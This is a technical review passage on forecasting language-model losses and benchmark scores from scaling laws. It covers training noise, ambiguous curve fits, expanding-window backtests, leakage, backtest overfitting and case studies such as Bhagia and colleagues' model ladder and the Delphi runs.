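Observers may see far more variation among comparable models than among repeated runs of one recipe. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes this variation in the forecast. It uses scores on 12 benchmarks from 285 open models in 170 families, where a family is a group of models with similar training. The framework gives each family its own starting level in four hidden skills, and the family's models gain skill with more parameters and training tokens. An S-shaped curve turns skill into an expected score μ for each benchmark.

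The actual score then varies around μ according to a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve that stays between 0 and 100%, with variance

μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ)

This is the formula for the squared standard error of a benchmark score, with 1 + φ in place of the number of questions. The fit estimates φ from how much the models vary. If comparable models differ by a standard deviation of 5 points around an expected score of 50%, then 1 + φ is 100, even if the benchmark has 10,000 questions.

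To build a prediction interval, Cai and colleagues repeatedly draw plausible values for the fitted constants and the model family's skills, each time drawing a score from the resulting Beta distribution. The interval is the middle 95% of these scores. They tested this on models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B, which they left out of the fit while keeping smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. Most were narrow, but they were wide for GPQA and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, where scores don't rise consistently with model size.

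Cai and colleagues then fixed the constants and skills at their average values and sampled only the scores. Most of the width remained, so it came mainly from variation between models rather than uncertainty about the fit. Adding more models to the table would therefore do little to narrow the intervals. Letting φ depend on size and training data narrowed some intervals and widened others.

This variation includes training and answer noise, but also every difference in recipe that family, size and token count don't capture. A simpler rule based on family and compute made slightly smaller errors in a comparison of point forecasts, which suggests that part of the variation is predictable and is therefore curve misfit, not noise. The intervals are a reasonable guide to how far a forecast might miss, but they don't measure the noise floor.

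### Curves that fit equally well

The straight-line formula has two constants to estimate. A scaling law with a floor has at least three, and different combinations of values can give almost identical curves over the fitted range. For instance, a higher floor with a steeper fall may fit the small models as well as a lower floor with a gentler fall, but the two curves diverge for larger models.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed an example with ten synthetic runs between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP and 2% noise in the losses. They gave the true curve a bend so that several power laws would fit it well, and found two whose fitting errors differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest fitted compute, reaching a given loss would take 74.6 times as much compute under one power law as under the other.

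They also calculated the range of forecasts from all curves whose fitting error was within 1% of the smallest possible. Their algorithm divides the possible constants into boxes, works out the smallest error that any curve in each box could have, and discards the box if that error is above the limit. The remaining forecasts at 300 times the compute ran from a loss of 0.12 to 0.24. On the illustrative S-shaped curve, a gap of that size centred on the midpoint corresponds to a 22-point difference in score.

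The 1% limit is strict. In an ordinary least-squares fit of three constants to ten runs, a 95% interval would include curves with a squared error up to about 80% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei use a different measure of fit, so the comparison is rough, but data with 2% noise clearly couldn't distinguish curves this similar. Slightly different noise could make either one fit better. Most of this ambiguity therefore counts as carried noise, and it is much larger than a straight-line calculation would suggest.

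Results on real models were similar. For four published sets of training runs, including those behind Llama 3, Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest fitted compute, the most extreme of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread is avoidable, because the standard procedure tries a grid of starting values and often stops short of the best fit. Its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. A more thorough search generally narrowed the range, but proving how narrow it could get for a law with five constants would have taken more computation than they had available. They used one training run per point and did not model seed noise.

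The choice of small models can also create ambiguity, because the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has separate terms for size (A/N^α) and data (B/D^β). *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every small model has the same number of training tokens per parameter, the fit can determine the sum of the two terms but can barely determine how it divides between them. Size and data then grow in proportion, and since α and β are usually close (0.34 and 0.28 in the original study), the two terms shrink at nearly the same rate.

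For example, suppose that α and β are both 0.3 and every small model has 20 tokens per parameter. One fit has A = 400 and B = 400, and another has A = 100 and B = 1,137. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both predict a loss of 1.12 above the floor. They also agree on every other model with that ratio, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. For the same model with 200 billion tokens, the first predicts 0.96 above the floor and the second 0.66.

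Kricheli and colleagues tested this by training about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. They compared fits to models with varied ratios against fits to models that all shared one of 12 fixed ratios. The fits to varied ratios predicted the same held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons. In a review of 24 published sets of runs, 13 had a narrower spread of ratios than Kricheli and colleagues recommend, although most of the fits to those 13 sets were still usable.

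One of the 13 was the ladder of Bhagia and colleagues, whose small models were trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Their 7-billion-parameter target was trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, so the forecast depended on how the fit divided the loss between size and data. If the large model will be trained on unusually many tokens per parameter, some of the small models should have a ratio at least that high.

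## How is a forecasting method tested on models that came later?

A curve can pass close to every known model and still miss the next one, because the forecaster chose its constants, and often its shape, to suit the known models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR fitted a curve in which the horizon doubles every seven months, and the curve explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models in METR's data. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential curve.

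The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since METR had fitted logarithms and the S-shaped curve has an extra constant. Ge and colleagues accept that the data can't rule out either curve, but the two lead to very different forecasts. The S-shaped curve passed its midpoint in June 2025, so it can never rise above twice its value at that date. An exponential curve from the same point would reach that ceiling in January 2026 and double it by August, so later models could show which curve was right.

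### Three tests, from lenient to strict

The most lenient test holds out the largest models. Bhagia and colleagues used this test, as did Bryant and Liu. It checks whether a curve extends to more compute under one recipe, but it can't show what happens when recipes change.

Holding out the latest models by release date is a stricter test, because newer models use new methods. Zhang and colleagues divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods, fitted their boundary to one period and tested it on the next. They scored only models whose compute fell within the range of the fitted ones, so they tested whether the boundary shifts over time but not whether it extrapolates to larger models. They later tested 2,400 more open models, some released a year after the leaderboard closed. The old boundary still held on most benchmarks, but not on hard maths problems, where scores at the same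 compute had kept rising.

The strictest test is to publish the forecast before the models exist. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this approach the gold standard for testing language models that predict world events, a related problem. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, describe an early example from finance, in which two researchers presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data.

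A published forecast also has to state which score will count. It should name the benchmark version, the scaffold, the date and who will run the test. Otherwise the forecaster could later choose between scores as far apart as OpenAI's and Epoch AI's for o3-mini. Checking a published forecast can take years, so researchers usually develop methods with backtests and can only confirm them later.

### A worked example

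In an expanding-window backtest, the set of fitted models grows as the test moves forward in time. Suppose a forecaster has eight models released three months apart and wants to test a straight line from release date to score:

1. Sort the models by release date and cut the list into four blocks of two.
2. Fit the line to block 1 and forecast block 2.
3. Add block 2 to the fitted models, fit the line again and forecast block 3.
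4. Add block 3, fit again and forecast block 4.
5. Pool the six errors.

The data are invented. The baseline forecast assumes no change, so it predicts that every new model will match the best score in the blocks fitted so far. Errors are the forecast minus the actual score, in points.

| Model | Released | Block | Score | Line | Error | No change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jan 2024 | 1 | 20 | – | – | – | – |
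| B | Apr 2024 | 1 | 26 | – | – | – | – |
| C | Jul 2024 | 2 | 38 | 32 | −6 | 26 | −12 |
| D | Oct 2024 | 2 | 36 | 38 | +2 | 26 | −10 |
| E | Jan 2025 | 3 | 48 | 45 | −3 | 38 | −10 |
| F | Apr 2025 | 3 | 54 | 51 | −3 | 38 | −16 |
| G | Jul 2025 | 4 | 57 | 60.4 | +3.4 | 54 | −3 |
| H | Oct 2025 | 4 | 58 | 67.1 | +9.1 | 54 | −4 |

The first line rises from 20 to 26 in one quarter, so it forecasts 32 for C and 38 for D. The second line, fitted to A, B, C and D, also has a slope of 6 points per quarter. It passes through their average score of 30 midway between B and C. E comes two and a half quarters after that midpoint, so the forecast for E is 30 + 2.5 × 6 = 45. The third line has a slope of 6.7 points per quarter.

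The line's mean absolute error is 4.4 points and its RMSE is 5.0, compared with 9.2 and 10.2 for the no-change forecast. A line fitted to all eight models at once would have a mean absolute error of only 2.8 points, but that figure measures fit rather than forecasting accuracy. For example, the first line fitted A and B perfectly but missed C by 6 points.

The overall average does not show a change in the last block, when progress slowed. In that block, the no-change forecast missed by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 6.2 for the line. This result matters more than the overall average for deciding whether to use the line for 2026, although it is based on only two models.

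The backtest also covers only forecasts three to six months ahead. Pimpale and colleagues faced the same limitation when they ran an expanding-window backtest on 38 models in four blocks. Some of their test windows lasted only two months, but their 2025 paper forecasts scores until early 2027. They acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods.

### Choosing a baseline

Almost any forecasting method looks good when compared with a weak baseline. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared two simple baselines for predicting how a fixed model would score on newer questions. Repeating the latest year's score gave an average error about a third smaller than using the average of all past years. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with dated questions, repeating the latest month's score cut the error by 45%. A new method tested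 only against the historical average could therefore seem like a large improvement even if it were no more accurate than repeating the latest score.

Predicting new models is a different task, but the same lesson applies, because when scores trend upwards, their all-time average falls far below the latest scores. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests forecasts of training runs and includes the last observed value among its simplest methods.

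Zhang and colleagues compared their S-shaped boundary with a baseline that ignored compute and drew the boundary at one constant score. On later models, the baseline's coverage missed the intended 98% by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and the S-shaped boundary's coverage missed it by 2.2. Using compute therefore reduced the average error by 1.4 points, a smaller benefit than the 2.2 alone would suggest. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods only with each other, so their ranking doesn't show how much any of them improves on a no-change forecast.

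### How later information leaks in

A backtest is meant to recreate what a forecaster could have known at the time. It fails to do this when something learned later affects the forecast or the choice of what to test. Sorting the models by date prevents only the most obvious cases.

Choosing the shape of the curve is one way hindsight can enter a backtest. Someone who has seen the slowdown at G and H could replace the line with an S-shaped curve, rerun the backtest and report a smaller error. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, warn that a test is no longer out of sample once the researcher has changed the model to pass it. Forecasters can avoid this by fixing the shape in advance, or by writing down a rule that chooses it again in each round using only the models fitted in that round.

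Forecasters also make choices before they draw a trend. To estimate a time horizon, METR first fits a curve relating task length to success. METR (2026) reported in March that reasonable alternatives to this curve would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35% and raise estimates of the task length that models complete 80% of the time by up to 100%. A researcher who tried several curves and kept the one that gave the smoothest trend would be using the outcome to choose the data.

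Benchmarks can be selected in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that their boundary was stable on four benchmarks but not on hard maths. If they had studied only those four, it would have looked reliable everywhere. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar survivorship bias in questions written from old news. A company that has closed gets little coverage, so few questions are about it. A benchmark that researchers abandoned because its scores were erratic may also be missing from today's tables. It is safer to use every benchmark in a collection that someone else assembled, as Pimpale and colleagues did with the six on a public leaderboard.

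An index of general ability may contain information from after the forecast date even when every score in the backtest is correctly dated. PC-1 is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, and the weights depend on which models are in the table. Pimpale and colleagues recalculated the weights in each round from the data available by then, and left out the benchmark they were trying to predict. Elo ratings are harder to correct. A rating depends on the whole pool of models, so an old model's current rating partly reflects votes comparing it with models released since. To avoid this, a backtest needs the ratings as they stood on the forecast date.

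Old scores can change too, when testers repeat them with newer prompts, scaffolds or tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its trend with a new set of tasks, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Over two years, the first figure implies 21-fold growth and the second 48-fold. A backtest that simulates a forecast made in 2024 but uses the new estimates relies on data that nobody had then. Paleka and colleagues cite a similar problem in finance, where the energy company Enron drastically revised several years of earnings in 2002, after which many databases no longer held the original figures. Forecasters can avoid this by saving dated copies of the tables they use.

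Related models often end up on both sides of the split. Developers can release many variants of one base model over several months, and a method fitted to the early variants can predict the later ones more easily. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported hard maths results for new variants of old base models separately from those for new model families. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* deals with a similar problem by holding out whole sweeps (groups of related training runs) when it retrains one of its predictors. Holding out a whole family is the right test for a forecast about an unfamiliar developer, but it is too strict if the aim is to predict the next model in a known family.

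Training on the test questions raises a later model's score, which can make a forecast that was too high look correct. Zhang and colleagues tested for this effect on AIME 2025 by predicting each model's score from its score on the older MATH-500. Across 90 models, those released after the exam did slightly better than predicted, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. This result makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule out a modest one. The method also wouldn't reveal a model trained on both benchmarks.

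Forecasters may already know what happened in the period used for the test. Arnott and colleagues point out that researchers have lived through the period they hold out, so even an honest first guess reflects what happened in it. Language models used as forecasters have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023. When they told it in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. They couldn't confirm that the model had been trained on later data, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. They suggest starting the test period a few months after the stated cutoff, or at the model's release date.

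### The best of many methods

Even a backtest with no leaks becomes misleading if the researcher tries many methods and reports the best. Investors call this backtest overfitting. They often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Bailey and colleagues considered N independent strategies with no skill, whose true Sharpe ratios are all zero. Measured over one year, each ratio is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1, and the best of them has an expected value of roughly

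(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw from a standard bell curve stays below with probability p, e is about 2.718 and γ is about 0.577. With ten strategies the result is 1.57, which would look impressive even though none of the strategies has any skill. More data lowers the expected best ratio, but slowly. With five years of data, it still reaches 1 after 45 strategies are tried.

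Holding out later data doesn't fully solve this. Arnott and colleagues describe a strategy that buys shares whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and bets against those with U in that position. It did well on data from 1963 to 1988 and even better from 1989 to 2015, with an excess return of nearly 6% a year over the whole period. The researchers had searched thousands of letter combinations, so some were bound to do well in both halves by luck.

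The same arithmetic applies to benchmark forecasts. Suppose ten methods all have a true RMSE of 5 points, and a researcher tests each on five held-out models. If the methods' errors are independent, the lowest measured RMSE will typically be about 2.6 points. In practice the effect is smaller, because methods tested on the same models tend to make similar errors. Arnott and colleagues note that 20 strategies with almost perfectly correlated results amount to a single trial.

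The most useful remedy is to report every method tried. Pimpale and colleagues did this for all six of theirs, so a reader can judge how far ahead the best one was. A forecaster can also choose a method using the early blocks, then test only that method, once, on the last block. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) estimates the chance of overfitting with a form of cross-validation that repeatedly splits the data into one part for choosing a method and another for checking it. This suits long records of returns better than a table of eight models.

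*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) reports that some investors use a cruder rule and halve the Sharpe ratio from any backtest. Doubling the best method's error would be about right in the ten-method example, but only because of the numbers chosen. The correct adjustment depends on how many methods the researcher tried and how much their errors overlap. Outsiders can't know either of these unless the researcher reports them.

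### How little a few models establish

A backtest error is an average over a handful of models, so it has its own sampling noise. Suppose the k errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The sum of their squares, divided by σ², then follows a chi-squared distribution with mean k and variance 2k. Its standard deviation relative to its mean is √(2k)/k = √(2/k). Taking the square root to get the RMSE halves the relative uncertainty, which gives

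relative uncertainty of the RMSE ≈ 1 / √(2k)

This is 32% for k = 5 and still 10% for k = 50. The worked example has six errors, but Pimpale and colleagues score only frontier models, which excludes D because C had already scored higher. The line's RMSE over the remaining five errors is 5.4 points. The 95% interval for its true value runs from 3.4 to 13.3 points, which is too wide to tell whether the method is good or poor.

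Such a small sample makes it hard to tell curve misfit from noise. With five held-out models, a method whose errors were pure noise would have an RMSE at least 1.49 times the noise floor in one backtest out of 20. If the forecaster treats any RMSE above that threshold as evidence of misfit, a backtest will detect a method whose true error is 1.5 times the noise floor only 43% of the time. With 20 models, the threshold falls to 1.25 times the noise floor and the chance of detection rises to 83%. A small backtest that finds no significant misfit is therefore weak evidence that the curve is right.

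The problem is worse because forecast errors are rarely independent. E and F both scored 3 points above the line, but this is weaker evidence that the line was too low than two independent errors would be. Both forecasts came from the same fitted line, so any error in its slope affected both. The models may also have improved for the same reason. The first models trained to reason at length appeared in late 2024, and a method fitted to earlier models could miss many later ones in the same direction. Scoring one model on six benchmarks doesn't produce six independent errors either, since a model that is better than expected usually beats its forecast on several of them.

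If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the number of independent errors that would give an equally precise RMSE is

effective k = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²)

Ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about three independent models, which raises the uncertainty of the RMSE from 22% to 40%. For the average error, which shows whether a method is consistently too high or too low, they count as fewer than two because the formula uses ρ instead of ρ². Adding more models from the same few months barely helps, since even an unlimited number with this correlation would count as only four for the RMSE and two for the average error. Models from other periods, developers and training methods add more information because their errors share fewer causes.

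## Do errors exceed the noise when a large model is predicted from small ones?

Predicting a large model from smaller ones trained the same way is the easiest kind of backtest to pass. If the errors exceed the noise even here, the likely cause is the curve or how the forecaster fitted it. Loss is the simplest case because predicting it requires no S-shaped curve and measuring it requires no sampled answers.

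### Is a 4% error in loss mostly noise?

The best scaling laws of Choshen and colleagues typically missed by about 4%, not much more than the 3.5% by which retraining alone can change results. The team collected losses from 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In each family they held out the largest model size, fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the rest, and averaged the relative error over all the large model's checkpoints after the first 30% of training. Assuming that the large model would match the best small one gave an average error of 18%, so the scaling laws were clearly useful.

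The 3.5% figure is the top of a range, and Choshen and colleagues took it from earlier work instead of measuring it on their own families. If 3.5% noise and 4% error were both typical, noise would explain most of the error. Squared errors add, so the curve would account for only √(4² − 3.5²), or 1.9%. Other measurements of training noise in loss are much lower. In the five retrainings of small language models described earlier, the standard deviation was about 0.008, which is 0.2% to 0.4% of a loss between 2 and 4.

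The 4% figure also pools very different cases. In one test, Choshen and colleagues borrowed some of the constants from another study and used checkpoints of only one smaller model size. They predicted the 7-billion-parameter model in the OLMo family to within 1%, but missed the 175-billion-parameter model in the OPT family by 15% to 37%. Some of the error was avoidable. For OPT and Pythia, leaving the first 10 billion tokens of each training run out of the fit reduced errors above 15% to between 4% and 10%, without changing the noise in the target.

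The error can be small, as it was for Delphi, an open series of models that share one recipe. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about one of the smaller models, the developers forecast the final loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters, to within 0.2%. They published the forecast in advance and used 300 times less compute than the large run. If training noise had a standard deviation of 3.5%, even a forecast from a perfect curve would fall within 0.2% only about one time in 20.

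*Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the same seven Delphi runs, which used 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP. The Delphi team's own forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.018 in loss. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted to 81 runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, had an error of 0.149. If the actual losses were between 2 and 3, that error is 5% to 7.5% of the loss, about the same as the typical error reported by Choshen and colleagues. Both forecasts had the same targets, and therefore the same target noise, so nearly all of the difference between them must come from the curves and how well the small runs determined them.

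A third method had a still lower error of 0.009. It used a neural network designed for small tables of data to predict how far each run would depart from the fitted formula. Its errors were 0.005 and 0.006 at the two smaller compute levels but 0.032 on the single largest run. Unlike the Delphi team, the researchers already had the results when they ran this test.

A 4% error would therefore be far above the noise for Delphi. The same may be true of many of the model families that Choshen and colleagues pooled, although nobody has retrained most of those models to check. A 4% error also has a large effect on scores. On the S-shaped curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for HellaSwag, a 4% error in bits-per-byte at the midpoint shifts the score by about 7 points, compared with 0.4 points for a 0.2% error.

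### Forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

Developers were forecasting benchmark scores before most of this research on noise. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law in 2023 to models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4 and used it to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval. The power law predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which followed a smooth curve even though larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. For Llama 3, Meta used compute to predict the probability of the right answer, then used that probability to predict the score on one benchmark, ARC-Challenge.

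Each forecast predicted the score of one very expensive model. Without a second training run, we can't tell how much that score would change, so a close match is hard to interpret. Results on a single benchmark also can't establish whether the method works in general.

### Eight benchmarks and one ladder

Bhagia and colleagues tested the two-step method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using a ladder of four model sizes, each trained for four lengths of time. The first step predicts bits-per-byte from size and data, and for this they averaged the last five checkpoints of each small model to reduce noise. The second step predicts the score from bits-per-byte, and for this they used about 1,400 checkpoints, smoothed over neighbouring ones. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and a perfect score, which kept the curve from taking an absurd shape on tasks where the small models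 did badly.

They also measured the standard deviation of the score over the last ten checkpoints of the largest of their small models. The table shows this checkpoint spread next to the forecast errors, all in points. The last column is the ordinary standard error for the 7-billion-parameter model, calculated from its approximate score and the number of questions. An asterisk marks a forecast error more than twice this standard error.

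| Benchmark | Questions | Error, 7B model | Error, 13B model | Checkpoint spread | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2* | 2.1* | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1* | 3.5* | 0.35 | 1.3 |
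| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 500 | 5.2* | 3.7 | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0* | 10.0* | 0.43 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4* | 11.1* | 0.40 | 1.4 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Errors on the first four benchmarks were within about 2 points, but errors on the two ARC tests were far larger.

All 16 errors are more than twice the checkpoint spread. The smallest relative to the spread, for the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU, is three times as large, and the ARC-Challenge errors are more than 25 times as large. However, the checkpoint spread understates the noise because it comes from one run of a model much smaller than the targets, so it excludes variation between seeds. On ARC-Challenge, the ten 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues differed by 0.87 points at the end of training, about twice the checkpoint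 spread here.

The ordinary standard error allows for more noise. When the questions are fixed and the answers aren't randomly sampled, the only noise in the target's score is training noise, which can't exceed the standard error if a model's errors on different questions are independent. Nine of the 16 forecasts still miss by more than two standard errors. Noise could explain the errors on MMLU, PIQA and Social IQa, but not those on ARC.

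Noise in the small models' scores could also have distorted the fitted curve. If the forecasters had fitted a straight line to these 16 models' scores against log compute, this noise would have given the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter target a standard deviation about 1.1 times that of a single model's score, and 1.3 times for the larger target. Training noise on ARC-Challenge is 0.87 points, so the noise in the forecast and in the target's own score would together have a standard deviation of 1.3 points for the smaller target, an eighth of the actual error. But the real method fits nine constants instead of two, so small amounts of noise could have moved its forecasts much further.

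ARC-Easy shows what went wrong. The fitted first step was

L(N, D) = 79,412/N^0.66 + 3,958/D^0.42 + 0.56

The last number in the formula is the floor, the lowest bits-per-byte any model should be able to reach. The formula predicts about 0.61 bits-per-byte for the 7-billion-parameter model. Bhagia and colleagues report that this forecast was 13.3% too high, which puts the actual value near 0.53. The actual value for the 13-billion-parameter model was near 0.51. Both values are below the supposed floor. The ladder model's bits-per-byte varied by only 0.0045 between checkpoints, so noise in the targets can't explain a gap this large. Either the formula has the wrong shape or the small models weren't enough to determine its floor.

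A second set of forecasts from the same ladder supports this. Bhagia and colleagues replaced bits-per-byte on the right answers with loss on general web text. The errors for the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 0.9 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.0 on ARC-Easy, and those for the 13-billion-parameter model fell to 2.5 and 1.7. The target scores were the same in both sets of forecasts. Unless errors in the new forecasts happened to cancel large chance deviations in both targets, at least three quarters of the original ARC errors came from the forecasting method.

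General loss still isn't the better choice, because it gave larger errors for both targets on MMLU, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. A developer also wouldn't have known in advance which version to use for which benchmark, and choosing the better one for each benchmark afterwards would bring back the best-of-many problem.

Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and Winogrande out of the main set because they were noisier. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, had a checkpoint spread of 1.86 points, the highest of the ten benchmarks. The relative errors on the 7-billion-parameter model were 1.8% for BoolQ and 8.9% for Winogrande, so including both changes the average relative error only from 5.9% to 5.8%.

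However, these two results were partly luck. On Winogrande, the second step alone had an error of 23.7%, even when Bhagia and colleagues gave it the model's actual bits-per-byte. The full forecast was more accurate only because the first step's error partly cancelled the second's.

Errors grew as the compute gap between the small models and the target widened. The full ladder used 3.2% as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter model and predicted its MMLU score with a relative error of 1.3%. With small models that together used only 0.1% as much, the error was about 12%, or 6 points. Bhagia and colleagues also forecast a 32-billion-parameter model from the same ladder. The errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Target noise doesn't depend on the compute gap, so an error that grows with the gap must come from curve misfit or carried noise.

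These forecasts are all for scores based on the probability of the answer text. To forecast MMLU scores with lettered options, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the target models' own training, up to about halfway through for the smaller target and a quarter of the way for the larger. The errors were only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but by that stage the developer has already spent much of the money the forecast was meant to protect.

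### When the small models score near zero

On hard benchmarks that require written answers, every model in the ladder may score close to zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues give an extreme example from the released Qwen2.5 models. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to the two smallest predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. When the small models score near zero, noise of a few tenths of a point can determine whether the fitted curve rises slowly or steeply, and so cause a very large forecast error.

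Their remedy is to give the models help and fit one curve to both compute and amount of help. For the released families, they used two simple kinds of hint. One shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and the other shows the whole solution with some words hidden. The forecast is the average of the two resulting curves' values at zero help. For Qwen2.5 on AIME, this reduced the error from 88 points to 3.

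Across all the reported families and benchmarks, including GSM8K, AIME and a very difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. The study focused on cases where some but not all models in a family scored zero, which is where hints should help most. The benefit should be smaller for a developer whose small models already score well above zero.

In their experiments with Delphi, they also measured carried noise directly, which is rare. They had three training runs at every compute level except the largest, so they could fit the hinted curve either to the average of the runs or to one run per level. They did this for nine sets of small models, using the version of the method in which a stronger model influences each token. The mean forecast error was 3.3 points with averaged runs and 10.2 points with single runs. The target and the type of curve were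 the same in both cases, so the extra error came from random variation between the small models' training runs.

Averaging three runs reduces noise by a factor of √3, so even if noise had caused the whole 10.2-point error, averaging would be expected to reduce it only to 5.9 points. The actual error fell further. The noise in the original runs may have been unusually large, or the fitted curve, which has six constants, may be more sensitive to noise than a simple average is. Either way, a developer who trains one model at each size could mistake noise carried into the prediction for a failure of the scaling law.

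The remaining 3.3 points aren't far above the 1 or 2 points of training noise that seem reasonable for an established skill. But the largest Delphi model, which scored 25.9% on GSM8K, had only one run, and its training noise could well be larger because models of its size were just learning school maths.

### Tasks without a smooth trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took a broader look at existing results. They plotted score against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, roughly linear trend, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

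- Inverse: the score falls as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction.
- Noisy: the score improves, but erratically.
- Trendless: the score shows no clear pattern.
- Breakthrough: the score stays flat and then rises quickly.

Lourie and colleagues examined how well a line fitted existing models and didn't forecast held-out ones, so the 61% is not a forecast failure rate. An S-shaped curve describes the breakthrough tasks better than a line does, so those tasks count as misfits only if the forecaster uses a line. Inverse scaling doesn't fit any curve that can only rise.

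The other groups are harder to classify, because noise can produce all three patterns. Suppose retraining typically moves a score by 2 points, and a larger model is truly 3 points better than a smaller one. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the larger model will score lower about one time in seven. In a ladder with several such steps, at least one reversal is quite likely. Lourie and colleagues didn't measure training noise or report in their text how many tasks are in each group, so we can't tell how much of the other 61% is noise and how much is misfit.

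They found that the pattern can depend on the experiment when they compared ten tasks that appeared in two collections of models. BoolQ scores showed no trend in one collection, but only because the models there covered a narrow range of loss. The scores clearly rose in the other collection, which covered a wider range. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean curve in the narrower collection but changed direction in the wider one. The two studies differed in setup, including the number of answer choices for CommonsenseQA, and this may explain at least part of the difference between its two curves.

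Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and forecast scores on 12 common benchmarks directly from compute. In their main comparison of direct curves, the average error was 2.0 points. They argue that, as long as the training data stays the same, scores become predictable above a certain amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks. When they retrained the models on web text alone, scores on code and maths stayed near chance, but scores still followed smooth curves on the eight benchmarks where models got more than 10 points above chance.

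Three of their benchmarks also appear in the retraining experiment by Madaan and colleagues, so the prediction errors can be roughly compared with the noise. If a curve were perfect and the noise normally distributed, the mean absolute error would be about 0.8 times the standard deviation between training runs. The table uses the standard deviations at the end of training.

| Benchmark | Mean absolute error (Krajewski and colleagues) | Error expected from training noise alone |
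|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| HumanEval | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 points | 0.1 points |

The recipes and model sizes differ, so only large gaps between error and noise are informative. The ARC-Challenge and HumanEval forecasts may be about as good as any forecast of a single run can be. The HellaSwag error is only 3 points, but that is about 30 times what training noise would produce, so the curve must be wrong.

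Krajewski and colleagues also tried a power law with a bend. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the bend reduced the error from 2.6 points to 0.4, so most of the simpler curve's error there wasn't noise in the targets. But the bend increased the error on other benchmarks, including GSM8K, where it rose from 5.6 points to 8.1.

The two papers are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues avoided scores close to chance, changes of data and long extrapolations, and so avoided many of the situations that Lourie and colleagues describe. Over longer extrapolations, even a single benchmark can become hard to forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* reports a backtest on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Forecasts were useful if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's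 compute. When the fit included only models below that range, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

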